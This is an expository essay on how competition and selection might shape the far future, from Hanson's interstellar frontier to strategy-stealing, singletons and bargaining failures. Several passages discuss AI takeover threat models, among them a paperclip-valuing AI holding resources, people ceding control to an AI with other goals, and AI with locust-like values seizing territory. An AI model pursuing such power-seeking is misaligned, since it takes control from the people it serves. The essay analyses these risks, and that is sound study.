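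Settlers at the edge go as fast as they can while still leaving one successor each, on average. If they were leaving two, some lineage could risk longer flights, lose more seeds, and still survive and pull ahead of the rest.

In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds fail every 10 light-years (a light-year is the distance light travels in a year). A colony grows fast at first and then runs short of easy resources. In each row of the table, the colony sends its seeds the farthest distance at which one is still expected to survive.

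| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Length of flight (light-years) | Years in flight | Speed of advance (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 40 | 80 | 0.400 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 100 | 200 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 4,096 | 120 | 240 | 0.353 |

Colonies that launch after 40 years lead the expansion. Those that leave sooner have too few seeds for a long flight, and those that wait longer gain little because their growth has slowed. A colony that launched after 40 years but sent its seeds only 90 light-years would have two surviving successors instead of one. Its lineage would double in every generation but still fall behind the leaders, because it would advance at only 0.409 times the speed of light. Like the hyperswarming bacteria, the leaders give up some multiplication to spread faster.

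Suppose a colony spends half its resources on music. It can launch only 512 seeds, so they can fly only 90 light-years, and after 100,000 years its lineage is about 760 light-years behind the leaders. A colony that spends 1% on music falls about 10 light-years behind in the same time. By then other settlers have taken the oases ahead of it, which is why colonies at the edge spend almost all their resources on moving on.

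The leaders would also devote a lot of resources to making tougher seeds. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives its flight, halving the failure rate per light-year raises that to one in a million. A colony would therefore devote up to a million times as many resources to each tougher seed.

The model needs a good many assumptions:

- Nothing travels faster than light, and technology has stopped improving and is available to everyone.
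- Each oasis has limited resources, and neighbouring oases gain little by developing them together.
- Long voyages fail so often that many short hops are faster than one long one.
- Colonies act independently, and nobody enforces property rights in empty oases.
- Settlers' strategies differ, descendants keep their ancestors' strategies, and the expansion lasts for enough generations to sort them.

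In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter about life in a million years, Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that this package fits at least 5% of our descendants, which is far from predicting that it will happen.

### What the leaders leave behind

Most of the settled volume will eventually be far behind the edge, so the settlers there matter more than the leaders. In the 1998 paper, colonists who fall behind keep trying to catch up. They launch seeds as soon as growth slows and leave little behind, so the expansion resembles a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Hanson suggests that such a wave could already have passed our region without touching the Solar System. If so, astronomers should find nearby shortages of the resources that support the fastest growth, and perhaps some debris.

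The later chapter is less bleak. A colony at the edge can leave a few settlers behind while slowing down only slightly, and they can fill the surrounding oases before anyone else arrives. Selection at the edge disfavors leaving settlers behind, but only weakly. Hanson therefore expects the character of the settled regions to depend on fairly arbitrary facts about who stayed and what they wanted. Winning the race would still matter, because the people who stay descend from the lineages that arrived first, but they need not care only about travelling fast.

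### Growth in a sphere

In a flask with unlimited food, a type growing at a rate of 0.9 a year would go from half of the population to 99% in 46 years if its rival grew at 0.8. In space, a settler expanding at 0.9 times the speed of light would gain a much smaller advantage over one expanding at 0.8 times, provided they started far apart, like the variants on separate plains. Each would fill a sphere, whose volume increases with the cube of its radius, so the faster settler's volume would always be (0.9/0.8)³, or about 1.42, times the slower one's. Its share of their combined territory would stay at about 59%.

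The replicator equation still applies, so a population gains share only if it grows faster than the average. The volume of a sphere expanding at a constant speed grows at the rate 3/t, where t is its age, whatever the speed. Both territories therefore grow by 0.3% a year after 1,000 years and by 0.0003% after a million, and neither gains share. A population that tried to keep growing by even 1% a year would be growing faster than its territory after 300 years.

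Hanson applies the same cube rule to a second, slower wave of settlers. At 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half as much volume. But this holds only while the two spheres are separate. If both waves start together, the faster one takes all the new territory.

Most cases lie between these two. Suppose the slower settler starts at a distance d from the faster one. Directly away from the faster settler, it has a head start of d, and it keeps arriving first until it is

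d × v₂/(v₁ − v₂)

from home, where v₁ is the faster speed and v₂ the slower. If they start 10 light-years apart and travel at 0.9 and 0.8 of light speed, the slower settler's territory ends 80 light-years from home even on its best side. The faster one has everything beyond that. (This assumes that seeds can fly past occupied oases.)

If settlers could expand forever, any lasting difference in speed would eventually leave the slower one surrounded by the faster one's territory. But the expansion of space limits how far they can go. Galaxies now more than about 15 billion light-years away are receding too fast for anything launched today to reach them. If the difference in speed is small enough, the slower settler may therefore never be surrounded.

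### The price of wanting something else

Carl Shulman used this limit in a 2012 reply to the worry about "locusts", settlers that care only about growing and consuming. He imagined them racing a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives. That civilisation can spread as fast as the locusts do if it waits to create those lives until there is no more territory to claim.

Until then, it only has to carry an instruction about what to do later. A self-copying probe already needs a huge amount of technical and astronomical data, and Shulman guessed that the instruction might add a billionth to it. Data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the extra material might slow travel by only a trillionth. After the locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the others would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four light-days. Differences in the distances between stars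 would matter far more.

A civilisation that began close to locusts would have to match their speed almost exactly. If they started 10 light-years apart and the civilisation was slower by one part in a trillion, it would still be first to everything on its side out to 10 trillion light-years. That is hundreds of times further than anyone can go, so the two would split the reachable universe about evenly. If it was slower by one part in a billion, it would begin to lose its most distant territory.

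So to keep pace, the happy civilisation would also have to burn the resources its rivals burn. If dismantling whole solar systems made settlers noticeably faster, it would have to dismantle them too. Shulman expected this to stop towards the end, because there is no reason to burn the last oases when there is nowhere left to go. How much would already be gone by then depends on how many resources it takes to travel faster.

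The plan also requires the settlers to stay patient for billions of years and keep wanting the same things. Shulman pointed out that digital minds can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes accidental mutation far rarer than in living things. Such a mind could still change its aims through learning or argument, or because someone decided the old instructions were a mistake.

### A few very long flights

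Hanson's settlers hop from star to star. If each flight covered 100 light-years, a lineage would need 150 million generations to cross 15 billion light-years, giving selection plenty of time to remove the slightest hesitation. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, instead considers settlers who aim directly at distant galaxies. He and Stuart Armstrong had earlier calculated that a small fraction of one solar system's resources could send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, where they would build more probes to settle the individual stars. A lineage would then go through few generations before reaching the most distant galaxies, so new variants would have little time to arise and outrun the rest.

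Stopping on the way helps a probe travel farther, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. A probe launched once at half the speed of light can reach galaxies about 4 billion light-years away. If it stops every billion years to regain its original speed, it can reach about 7.5 billion light-years. Stopping more often adds very little, since even continuous boosting would extend the range only to 7.7 billion. Settlers can therefore cover long distances without Hanson's millions of generations.

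Speed also becomes poor value as it approaches the speed of light. Suppose a civilisation makes a fraction f of its launch material into probes and converts the rest into energy to propel them, with no losses. Their speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is

√(1 − f²)

If half of the material is fuel, the probes travel at 87% of light speed. With 90% fuel they reach 99.5%, and with 99% they reach 99.995%. Dust and radiation also limit their speed, because at these speeds a small grain hits with the energy of a bomb and the thin gas between stars acts as a beam of high-energy protons.

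Sandberg concludes that fast settlement need not waste a significant part of what it reaches. He estimates that the mass of one solar system would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes to each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. Settlers who burned the other stars as well ("locusts") would gain little speed.

The exception is a race in which all rivals have reached the speed limit. Each extra probe is then another chance to arrive before a competitor's probe or to survive when that probe fails, so the race could use up any amount of material. Early waste does more harm if the resources would be more useful later, as they might be for computing, which takes less energy in a colder universe. Sandberg puts the possible loss from using resources too early at a factor of 10³⁰.

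Hanson's model and Sandberg's differ mainly on whether seeds can survive very long flights. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. In Sandberg's model of collisions, the number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with distance. If a probe would have one fatal collision per voyage on average, about three launches are enough. At an average of ten, the sender needs about 22,000 probes, and at fifty, about 5 × 10²¹. A long flight is therefore either fairly easy or hopeless, with little in between. Nobody knows enough about intergalactic dust and probe design to say which, so the number of generations, and therefore the strength of selection, is unknown.

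### The race before the race

Sandberg finds that when two groups set out from the same place with the same technology, the one with more resources wins everything. It sends the same probes to the same destinations but gives each a little more energy. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few valuable targets, but if the richer group finds out, it can do the same.

Leaving immediately can be a mistake even for a rich group. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The other group would need about 360 years to go straight there, but it can arrive after 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster trip. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. The rich group could have won by using the same method.

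What happens later may therefore depend on who starts with the most resources. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that one actor could gain control before interstellar settlement begins, either on Earth or in the Solar System. Within the Solar System, distances are short enough for exponential growth to continue for a while. Machines could mine asteroids and build solar collectors around the Sun, and the collectors could power more mining. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan to build a swarm of such collectors, 99% of the mining takes place in the last four years. By the essay's estimate, if one actor invested $500 million to start this process, a rival who began four years later would need $40 billion to catch up.

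Readers of the essay pointed out that rivals with the same technology would have no reason to wait four years. They also noted that building the swarm in secret would be very hard because most of the technology doesn't exist yet. One compared the gap to that between a medieval blacksmith's work and a modern battery factory. Others thought growth on Earth might settle the matter first. If doubling times differ while growth is still exponential, the faster multiplier could win on Earth and set out with most of the resources. Growth would slow once settlement became a sphere expanding through space, but too late to help the others.

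### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's patient settlers and Sandberg's rich group both copy whatever a competitor does while keeping their own aims. Christiano (2019) generalizes this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources and power that people can later use for whatever they decide they want.

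The name comes from a proof about games where an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. The second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If they did, the first player could also win by making any opening move and then following that strategy as if playing second.

Suppose people who want happy lives control 90% of the world's resources and an AI that wants paperclips controls 10%. If each invests equally well, both grow at the same rate and the shares stay at 90% and 10%. They differ only at the end, when one side builds homes and the other builds paperclips. Natural selection favors neither set of values, because both multiply at the same rate.

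Christiano assumed this for the sake of an argument about AI safety, and the post discusses ways it could be false. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that respects its user's mistaken wishes may do worse than one that pursues a goal without interference. Christiano answered that users needn't give detailed instructions such as "start a car company" and can instead ask their AI to acquire influence for them and make sure they stay in control of it.

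That reply applies to people who know they are in a competition and want to stay in it. Christiano also worries about people who don't, and who might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed sensible at the time. People who care less about the distant future would also be at a disadvantage. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss of share that leaves the later dynamics unchanged, but Wei Dai replied that a single loss could still eliminate much of the future's potential value.

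Institutions may also fail to use available strategies. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that companies, police forces and governments might control the AI systems that protect people. Settling other stars may be outside these institutions' mandate, or their leaders may oppose it. A rival AI without such limits could then take most of the reachable universe, even though its opponents were able to race it.

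### Will values and competition separate?

If strategy-stealing works, competition should eventually stop shaping values. In the past, a lineage that preferred play to work tended to lose ground to one that preferred work. But a lineage that loves play and understands the competition can work just as hard now and play later. Once minds are this far-sighted and can pass on their aims exactly, the mix of values would stop changing.

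Passing on aims exactly is the weak step, because it takes time to check that a successor designed to be better still wants the same things. A rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the check. If checking lowers growth from 10% a year to 9%, a rival that starts at the same size and skips it will be about 2.5 times as large after a century.

Carelessness also has a disadvantage, because a careless lineage may soon have successors with quite different aims, whose gains count for other types, as those of the drudges' faulty offspring do. Indifference to successors' values spreads only if the successors inherit it. Competition might therefore favour a middle level of care, with values drifting slowly and selection acting on the drift.

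Redesign is also mainly a problem while technology is improving. Hanson's frontier model assumes that technology has stopped improving, so a colony can launch exact copies of a seed that already works, and checking a copy is much easier than checking a new kind of mind. The patient civilisation therefore has a better chance of keeping its values on the frontier than in the hurried period before it, when each generation of AI may differ greatly from the last.

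### Rivals who want the race itself

In the 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith separates two problems that people often conflate. In the first, the competitors would all prefer to stop competing. Two countries in an arms race would rather spend the money on something else, and settlers who want happy lives and settlers who want paperclips would both rather not burn galaxies they hope to use. An agreement they could all trust would leave them all better off.

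Locusts want to burn resources, so they have no reason to sign an agreement against it. Carlsmith imagines them arriving in a new galaxy and using it up for a 1% gain in speed towards the next. Nobody else can copy this without giving up what they were competing for, so strategy-stealing fails here.

Suppose burning 99% of each galaxy does make the locusts faster, and they start 10 light-years from the other settlers. If the others refuse to copy them, their territory extends at most about 1,000 light-years from home, a small part of one galaxy. If they copy them, they keep 1% of everything in roughly half of the reachable universe, which is far better but still a terrible result. Sandberg's estimates suggest that so much burning would add much less speed than this example assumes, but they depend on long flights being possible.

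Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values could be at a disadvantage:

- A rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal.
- The most competitive methods may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which would be bad even if good agents used them and won.
- Good agents may have to protect frail human bodies.
- A rival may care less about value drift and spend less on preventing it.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
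- Less reflective or cautious agents may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

Most of these would matter more on Earth than in space. Lying is not much use against rivals thousands of light-years away, and a probe has no human body to protect. Caution could be a disadvantage at the start. If two groups have equally fast probes and one spends a year thinking before launching, the other can get everywhere a year earlier. The delay may be worthwhile if it leads to a better probe, since over a billion light-years a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a lost year. Once technology has stopped improving, waiting can no longer produce such a gain.

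Carlsmith admits that choosing locusts as the example is "a little cheat-sy", because it means searching all possible values for the ones that best defeat strategy-stealing. Other bad values might have the same handicaps as good ones, as when a paperclip maker is just as reluctant to burn metal. But Carlsmith also sees a steady pressure toward locust-like values, since an agent that values power or growth for its own sake may have an advantage over one that wants them only as a means.

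### Can settlers keep what they reach?

In the scenarios so far, the first settlers always keep their territory. Sandberg assumes this partly because defenders could destroy their own resources before an invader took them, leaving the invader with a loss. That would not deter an attacker who wanted something other than resources. Hanson thinks that even a moderately developed oasis could fight off seeds with little effort, but that attackers might be able to build long-range weapons to destroy it.

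In a talk for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy has a single civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing important left to invent. Millidge considers three kinds of weapon.

A laser attack would come without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. A beam powered by all the stars in a galaxy could deliver about 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow Earth apart in roughly a thousandth of a second. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second could be about a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun away from where the attacker expected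 it.

The second weapon is a projectile that moves at close to the speed of light and can steer towards its target. At 90% of light speed, it arrives more than a quarter of a million years after the light from its launch, so a defender who notices the launch has time to prepare. Without destroying the projectile, the defender can use a short-range laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than the attacker used to launch it. Invasion ships are the least effective, because they have to brake, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years before they arrived.

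Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage. Wiblin says each galaxy would probably end up belonging to whoever settled it first, and even a paperclip maker would make more paperclips by staying at home. On this view, the fastest settlers could still take over by claiming most of the territory, but they could not displace anyone already established.

Strong defence makes the initial land grab more important, because whoever loses a galaxy in the first few million years has little hope of getting it back. To protect itself, Millidge's well-defended civilisation also gives up fixed cities and dense centres of computing and scatters itself over constantly moving habitats, so its largest minds think more slowly. Fear of attack could therefore lead a peaceful civilisation to give up some of what it values, even if nobody ever attacks.

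The conclusion is less certain than the detail suggests. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, claims that Millidge's figure for the size of the laser is wrong by ten orders of magnitude, though it accepts that the main conclusion may still be right. By the usual formula for focusing light, hitting a spot 300 km wide in the next galaxy with near-infrared light would take an array about half as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. The attacker has to focus the light over that distance, so a mistake here probably strengthens the case for defence.

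Distance matters more, because Millidge's case depends on delays of millions of years. Between neighbouring stars, where the delay is only a few years or decades, Millidge accepts that attack and defence are much more evenly matched. If locusts arose inside a settled galaxy, their neighbours would have far less protection than another galaxy would. They would also face an arms race that no treaty could end, because the locusts would be willing to put all their resources into weapons.

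Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people say that defence wins in space. One reader of the talk put the chance that it does at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The same reader raised the possibility of vacuum decay, in which someone tips empty space into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. Physicists don't know whether anyone could trigger this. If a small group could, a civilisation that matched its rivals' speed for billions of years and defended every galaxy it settled might still lose all of them.

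## What could stop a takeover, and must it be a single authority?

A civilisation that doubts it can outrun or resist fast multipliers could try to keep them from spreading by weakening any of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Exact copying and bans on certain agents reduce variation, while taxes, quotas and property rights reduce differential reproduction. It has less room to restrict inheritance if it wants its own values to last, because its descendants must inherit them.

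### Preventing new variants

Digital minds could make accidental mutations extremely rare by checking their copies for errors. If one copy in a thousand had an error and each independent check missed one faulty copy in a thousand, only one copy in a trillion would be faulty and still pass three checks. Bostrom adds that engineers could encrypt the control system of a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would destroy it.

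But error checks would not stop uploads from changing as they learned or exchanged modules, which could unpredictably turn someone who loves leisure into someone who doesn't. To rule this out, a society would have to forbid experiments, self-improvement and reorganisation, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself. He calls a milder safeguard a safety pact: before changing itself, an upload would give a trusted agent, perhaps an unaltered copy of itself, the power to reverse the change. This protects people who worry about losing their values, but someone who wants to become a better multiplier would not agree to it.

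Exact copying protects a population that contains no fast multipliers. If some are already present, it may even make their takeover more certain, because all their descendants would also multiply fast, which is not true of the drudges or the Amish. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove existing fast multipliers.

Banning the creation of certain agents requires defining which ones are banned. Carlsmith mentions a ban on agents with locust-like values, but a member of the audience pointed out that the first such agents would probably have only partly locust-like values. An agent that wants money to fund an orchestra would pass any reasonable test, even if its successors came to want money for its own sake. Bostrom concludes that bans can help in clear cases, such as powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, but that a civilisation can't rely on them alone.

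### Taxes, quotas and subsidies

The alternative is to let fast variants exist but remove their advantage. Bostrom argues that laws and institutions already help determine which types are fit, so this would not amount to helping the weak and unfit. For example, a variant that multiplies fastest under one tax code may not do so under another.

Suppose some members of a population grow 3% a year and the rest grow 2%. A levy that takes a third of the faster group's growth brings it down to 2%, and each group's share of the population stops changing. But a fixed levy works only against the growth rates its designers planned for. A new variant capable of 4.5% would still grow 3% after the levy, so it would take over. A quota that held everyone to 2% would stop this variant too.

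Bostrom proposes combining a tax with a subsidy for the types worth keeping. Suppose an authority can move growth from one group to another without loss, and the fast group makes up a fraction x of the population. If the authority takes 1 − x percentage points from the fast group's growth and gives the proceeds to the slow group, both groups grow at

(2 + x)%

which is the population average. When the groups are equal in size, the levy is half a point and both grow at 2.5%. When the fast group is only one in a thousand, the levy has to be almost a full point, because the proceeds are too small to do much for everyone else.

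Bostrom would rather tax the outsourcing of mental functions than ban it, since a tax still lets people outsource where the returns are greatest. He would also leave alone most agents that lack consciousness or hobbies. Many of them would be useful, and he would restrain only those that threaten to reduce the room for everyone else.

Bostrom gives three reasons why play may not survive even if the people who value it pay for it themselves. Powerful competitors might rob them, openly or by influencing governments. Their own values, or their children's, might change. And the survival of beings who enjoy life is a public good, so everyone has a reason to let others pay for it. If a contribution of $100 produced benefits worth $1,000, spread evenly over a million people, the giver would get back a tenth of a cent.

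### How fast enforcement must be

Suppose the levy holds everyone to 2% except one member in a million, who escapes it and keeps growing at 3%. As in the earlier calculation, the evader's descendants need about 1,380 years to equal everyone else in number. An authority would have centuries to notice and respond.

Suppose the population consists of copyable minds. The levy limits them to doubling every two days, but one in a million escapes it and doubles every day, so the ratio of evaders to the rest doubles every two days. After about 20 of these doublings, or 40 days, the evaders are as numerous as the rest.

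Enforcers don't have to catch every evader, but they have to catch them faster than the evaders gain on everyone else. If the growth rates differ by d and inspectors come at intervals of τ, the share of evaders they must catch each time to stop evasion from spreading is

1 − exp(−dτ)

| Time between inspections | Share to catch: 3% against 2% a year | Share to catch: doubling every day against every two days |
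|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.003% | 29% |
| 1 week | 0.02% | 91% |
| 30 days | 0.08% | 99.997% |
| 10 years | 9.5% | far too late |

An ordinary court could enforce a rule on family size at its usual pace, but a rule on copying minds would need automatic checks, probably built into the hardware, that stop a forbidden copy from running. Anyone controlling how AI systems reproduce would face the same problem.

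### Property rights and unclaimed space

Secure property rights protect slow multipliers from displacement, but they don't prevent a takeover. If one family reinvests all its income and its neighbour spends everything on music, a court can stop the first family from seizing the neighbour's land, but it will not stop that family from becoming a thousand times richer.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect something like this to happen. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The process is occasionally reset by large wars or by heirs who squander their fortunes, which is a failure of inheritance in Lewontin's sense. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital such as hammers loses value when there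 aren't enough workers to use it. Full automation would remove that limit. They suggest that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors could end up controlling all the galaxies, and they see no obvious solution.

Almost everything in those galaxies is still unclaimed. If an authority assigned every star to an owner in advance and could enforce this, nobody would gain a star by arriving first. But anyone who ignored the rule would be hard to catch. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an email to Wei Dai, points out that property rights would matter only if they slowed settlement. Violators would then get ahead of the law-abiding settlers, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

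In the earlier example of space settlement, the fastest colonies sent their seeds 100 light-years at a time. Pursuers could advance faster by flying 110 light-years at a time, but then only one seed would survive for every two colonies that launched. Each flight would gain them about 1.7 light-years. To catch a settler with a lead of 10 light-years, 64 colonies would have to start the chase for an average of one to finish. A lead of 20 light-years would require 4,096 colonies.

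Wei Dai answered that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Bostrom would go further and give everyone sent into space a basic desire to obey certain laws, including one that required them to give their descendants the same desire. The required level of checking would rise as technology improved, and settlement could wait until the method was reliable enough. It would have to be extremely reliable, because if the reachable universe held 10²² colonies and each had one chance in a trillion of defecting, about ten billion would defect. Loyal neighbours might contain a defector deep inside settled territory, but one at the frontier could expand into open space.

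### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom argues that if a country taxed its fast multipliers and subsidised everyone else, selection would act on countries instead of individuals. The policy would make the country less productive, so rivals that pursue only growth would pull ahead. The country would eventually lose its influence, give up the policy or disappear. If it grows 2.5% a year and a rival that starts at the same size grows 3%, the rival will be about 1.6 times as large after a century and 148 times as large after a thousand years.

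The policy might not last that long, because a country that foresees its decline may give up its musicians and holidays well before anyone overtakes it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because a singleton has no outside competitors to penalise it for growing more slowly than it could.

The argument assumes that restraint slows a country's growth. Bostrom allows for an exception, and some controls would probably speed growth up. A country that stops its citizens from robbing one another should outgrow one that doesn't, just as honeybee policing may save a colony from wasted labour. But he is discussing activities that use resources, such as leisure, and competition from other countries would give no country a reason to protect those.

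The argument also assumes that the faster rival's growth eventually harms the slower country. Bostrom isn't sure that the less efficient side would die out in a war over resources. Unlike plants and animals, advanced agents can form alliances, and they might use mind-scanning to prove that they will never switch sides. Some agents who still enjoy life could negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe forever. Bostrom considers this a wasteful and risky way to get there, since the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, which people could have formed without the war.

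It also matters whether the singleton has rivals. Carlsmith accepts that a restrained civilisation would lose to fully grown power-maximising aliens or end up in a wasteful arms race with them, but guesses that no aliens are near enough to meet.

### How much counts as a single authority

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with two main powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. This definition is much broader than world government, though a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent colonies within reach.

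A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could meet this definition. So could a stable alliance of leading powers, a set of cultures that had come to share basic values, or even a self-enforcing moral code detailed enough to coordinate world society. A singleton might contain many independent agents with different aims and hardly interfere in their daily lives.

Suppose a code requires its followers to limit their growth, which costs them 20% of their income, and to do favours for one another. If everyone followed the code, the favours would add 50% to each person's income. With fewer followers, each one's gain shrinks in proportion, so at 40% participation it just covers the 20% cost. Followers have a reason to leave if participation is lower than that, but once it is higher, even people who don't believe in the code have a reason to join, and nobody has to be in charge.

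Cheats can exploit the code by pretending to follow it, which gets them the favours without giving up the 20%. *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, an Overcoming Bias post, argues that our forager ancestors' norms prevented the worst conflicts, but that selection mostly favoured people who were good at pretending to serve the group while conspiring with allies. Bostrom's code therefore works only if followers can detect cheats well enough.

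Shared values would make cheating less tempting, but people may not come to share values on their own. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues against expecting broad moral convergence, even under reasonably good conditions after very advanced AI arrives. Even if people did converge, a new variant with different values could still spread unless they acted to stop it.

According to Bostrom, the one thing all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems. The claim that only a singleton can control evolution is therefore close to the tautology that only global coordination can solve a global coordination problem. It still has some content, because the coordination must cover every serious rival, last, and be able to deal with threats, but it doesn't require anyone to rule the world.

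### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi gives three conditions, any one of which could in principle keep competition from determining the future. A world government, in Assadi's narrower sense, has a monopoly on legitimate force and can ban practices that would otherwise give a competitive advantage. Under strong multilateral coordination, separate powers restrain themselves by agreement. A strong defensive advantage lets a community ignore its competitors.

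People can coordinate on some problems without a ruler. The fishermen of Alanya share their fishing grounds without one, and countries have jointly limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Independent computer networks pass traffic to one another under common rules, although no authority can force them to. But these problems are easier than limiting growth, because a country that kept using CFCs would not have outgrown the rest of the world.

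Isolation has also stopped takeovers. For a long time, the farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere could not reach some remote islands. The Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean may be an example, and some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering.

The first two conditions overlap with Bostrom's singleton, since a strong and lasting enough agreement would count as one. Assadi admits that the line between a confederation and a government is blurred, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789. So Assadi and Bostrom differ mainly on defence.

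Even a perfect defence against displacement would not prevent a takeover. Hanson assumes that settled oases are easy to defend, yet still expects the behaviour of future settlers to depend on how strongly they coordinate.

A world government could form by consent. Existing global bodies have little power to coerce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from countries that seek nuclear weapons, but it can't send in troops. If such bodies gained the power to enforce their decisions directly, they would become a world government. A new religion or ideology could also spread unexpectedly, as Islam did in the seventh century.

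A single authority could also come about by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. The 95% figure seems too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 75%. That might still be enough for conquest, in which case the fastest-growing country would become the authority that controls everyone else's growth.

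Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, because human societies have tended to organise on larger and larger scales. Assadi observes that this trend is real, but that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Tomasik, in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), considers it unclear whether competition or a unified governing structure will determine the future.

### The chance that none of the three will hold

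If competition would certainly determine the future unless one of these conditions held, Assadi's argument gives a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If someone estimates these three probabilities at 60%, 70% and 50%, the minimum is 21%. A 10% chance that humanity will die out or lose control to AI first would lower it to about 19%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to stop competitive pressures.

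Assadi aims to show that dismissing the danger requires very confident beliefs about the future, but doesn't defend any particular numbers. But three moderately confident beliefs can be enough. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%.

But the conditions probably don't fail independently. Agreements may well be hard to reach in a world where no government formed. If a world government has an 80% chance of forming, but coordination has only a 30% chance without one and defence only a 40% chance without either, the minimum is 8.4% (20% × 70% × 60%).

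The formula also depends on its opening assumption, which could be wrong. Competition might happen to produce a future that people would have chosen, or fast multipliers might lose their advantage before they take over.

### Why rivals fail to agree

Agreement should be attractive, since a wasteful race leaves nearly everyone worse off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states so often fail to reach agreement and go to war instead. Suppose two equally strong powers both want a group of stars, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stars' value by fighting. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 50% − 10% = 40% of the value from a war. Both should therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each side between 40% and 60%.

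Fearon's argument does not apply to anyone who enjoys fighting for its own sake. Locusts would not sign a treaty against burning resources, but they might still agree to a border if war would leave them with less to burn.

Private information can also prevent a deal. Suppose one power secretly has an 80% chance of winning. It will refuse anything less than 70%, but its opponent still believes the odds are even and will give up no more than 60%. The stronger power can't just announce its strength, because a weaker one would make the same announcement. To prove its strength, it may have to reveal the plan that gives it the advantage.

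Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders refused to make concessions because they thought Japan was weak. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. If they had told Russia this, Russia would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

Even with no secrets, the powers may be unable to trust each other's promises. This commitment problem matters especially when growth rates differ, because one power is then always gaining on the other. Suppose a slow-growing power would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but its rival is growing so fast that the odds will soon reverse. With the same losses from fighting as before, war today would give the slow power 60% and the fast one 20%. Both would do better with a permanent split of 65% and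 35%. But once the fast power is stronger, it can demand up to 80%, because the slow power would then expect only 20% from a war. Because the slow power can foresee this, it attacks now.

A large advantage from striking first makes the problem worse. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is stable if

chance of winning when attacking first − chance of winning when attacked > the two sides' combined costs of war

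In the example of two equally strong powers, their combined losses from war are 20%. Suppose a power has a 65% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35% chance if it is attacked. That 30-point difference is larger than the combined losses, so every possible division tempts at least one power to attack. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced a case this extreme, even in July 1914. More often, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of acceptable deals and makes other disagreements more dangerous.

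Some disputes seem impossible to settle because nobody can divide the prize, such as a throne. The rivals could draw lots, but the loser might refuse to accept the result, so Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's analysis to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and argues that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state builds it.

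### Could technology make agreement easier?

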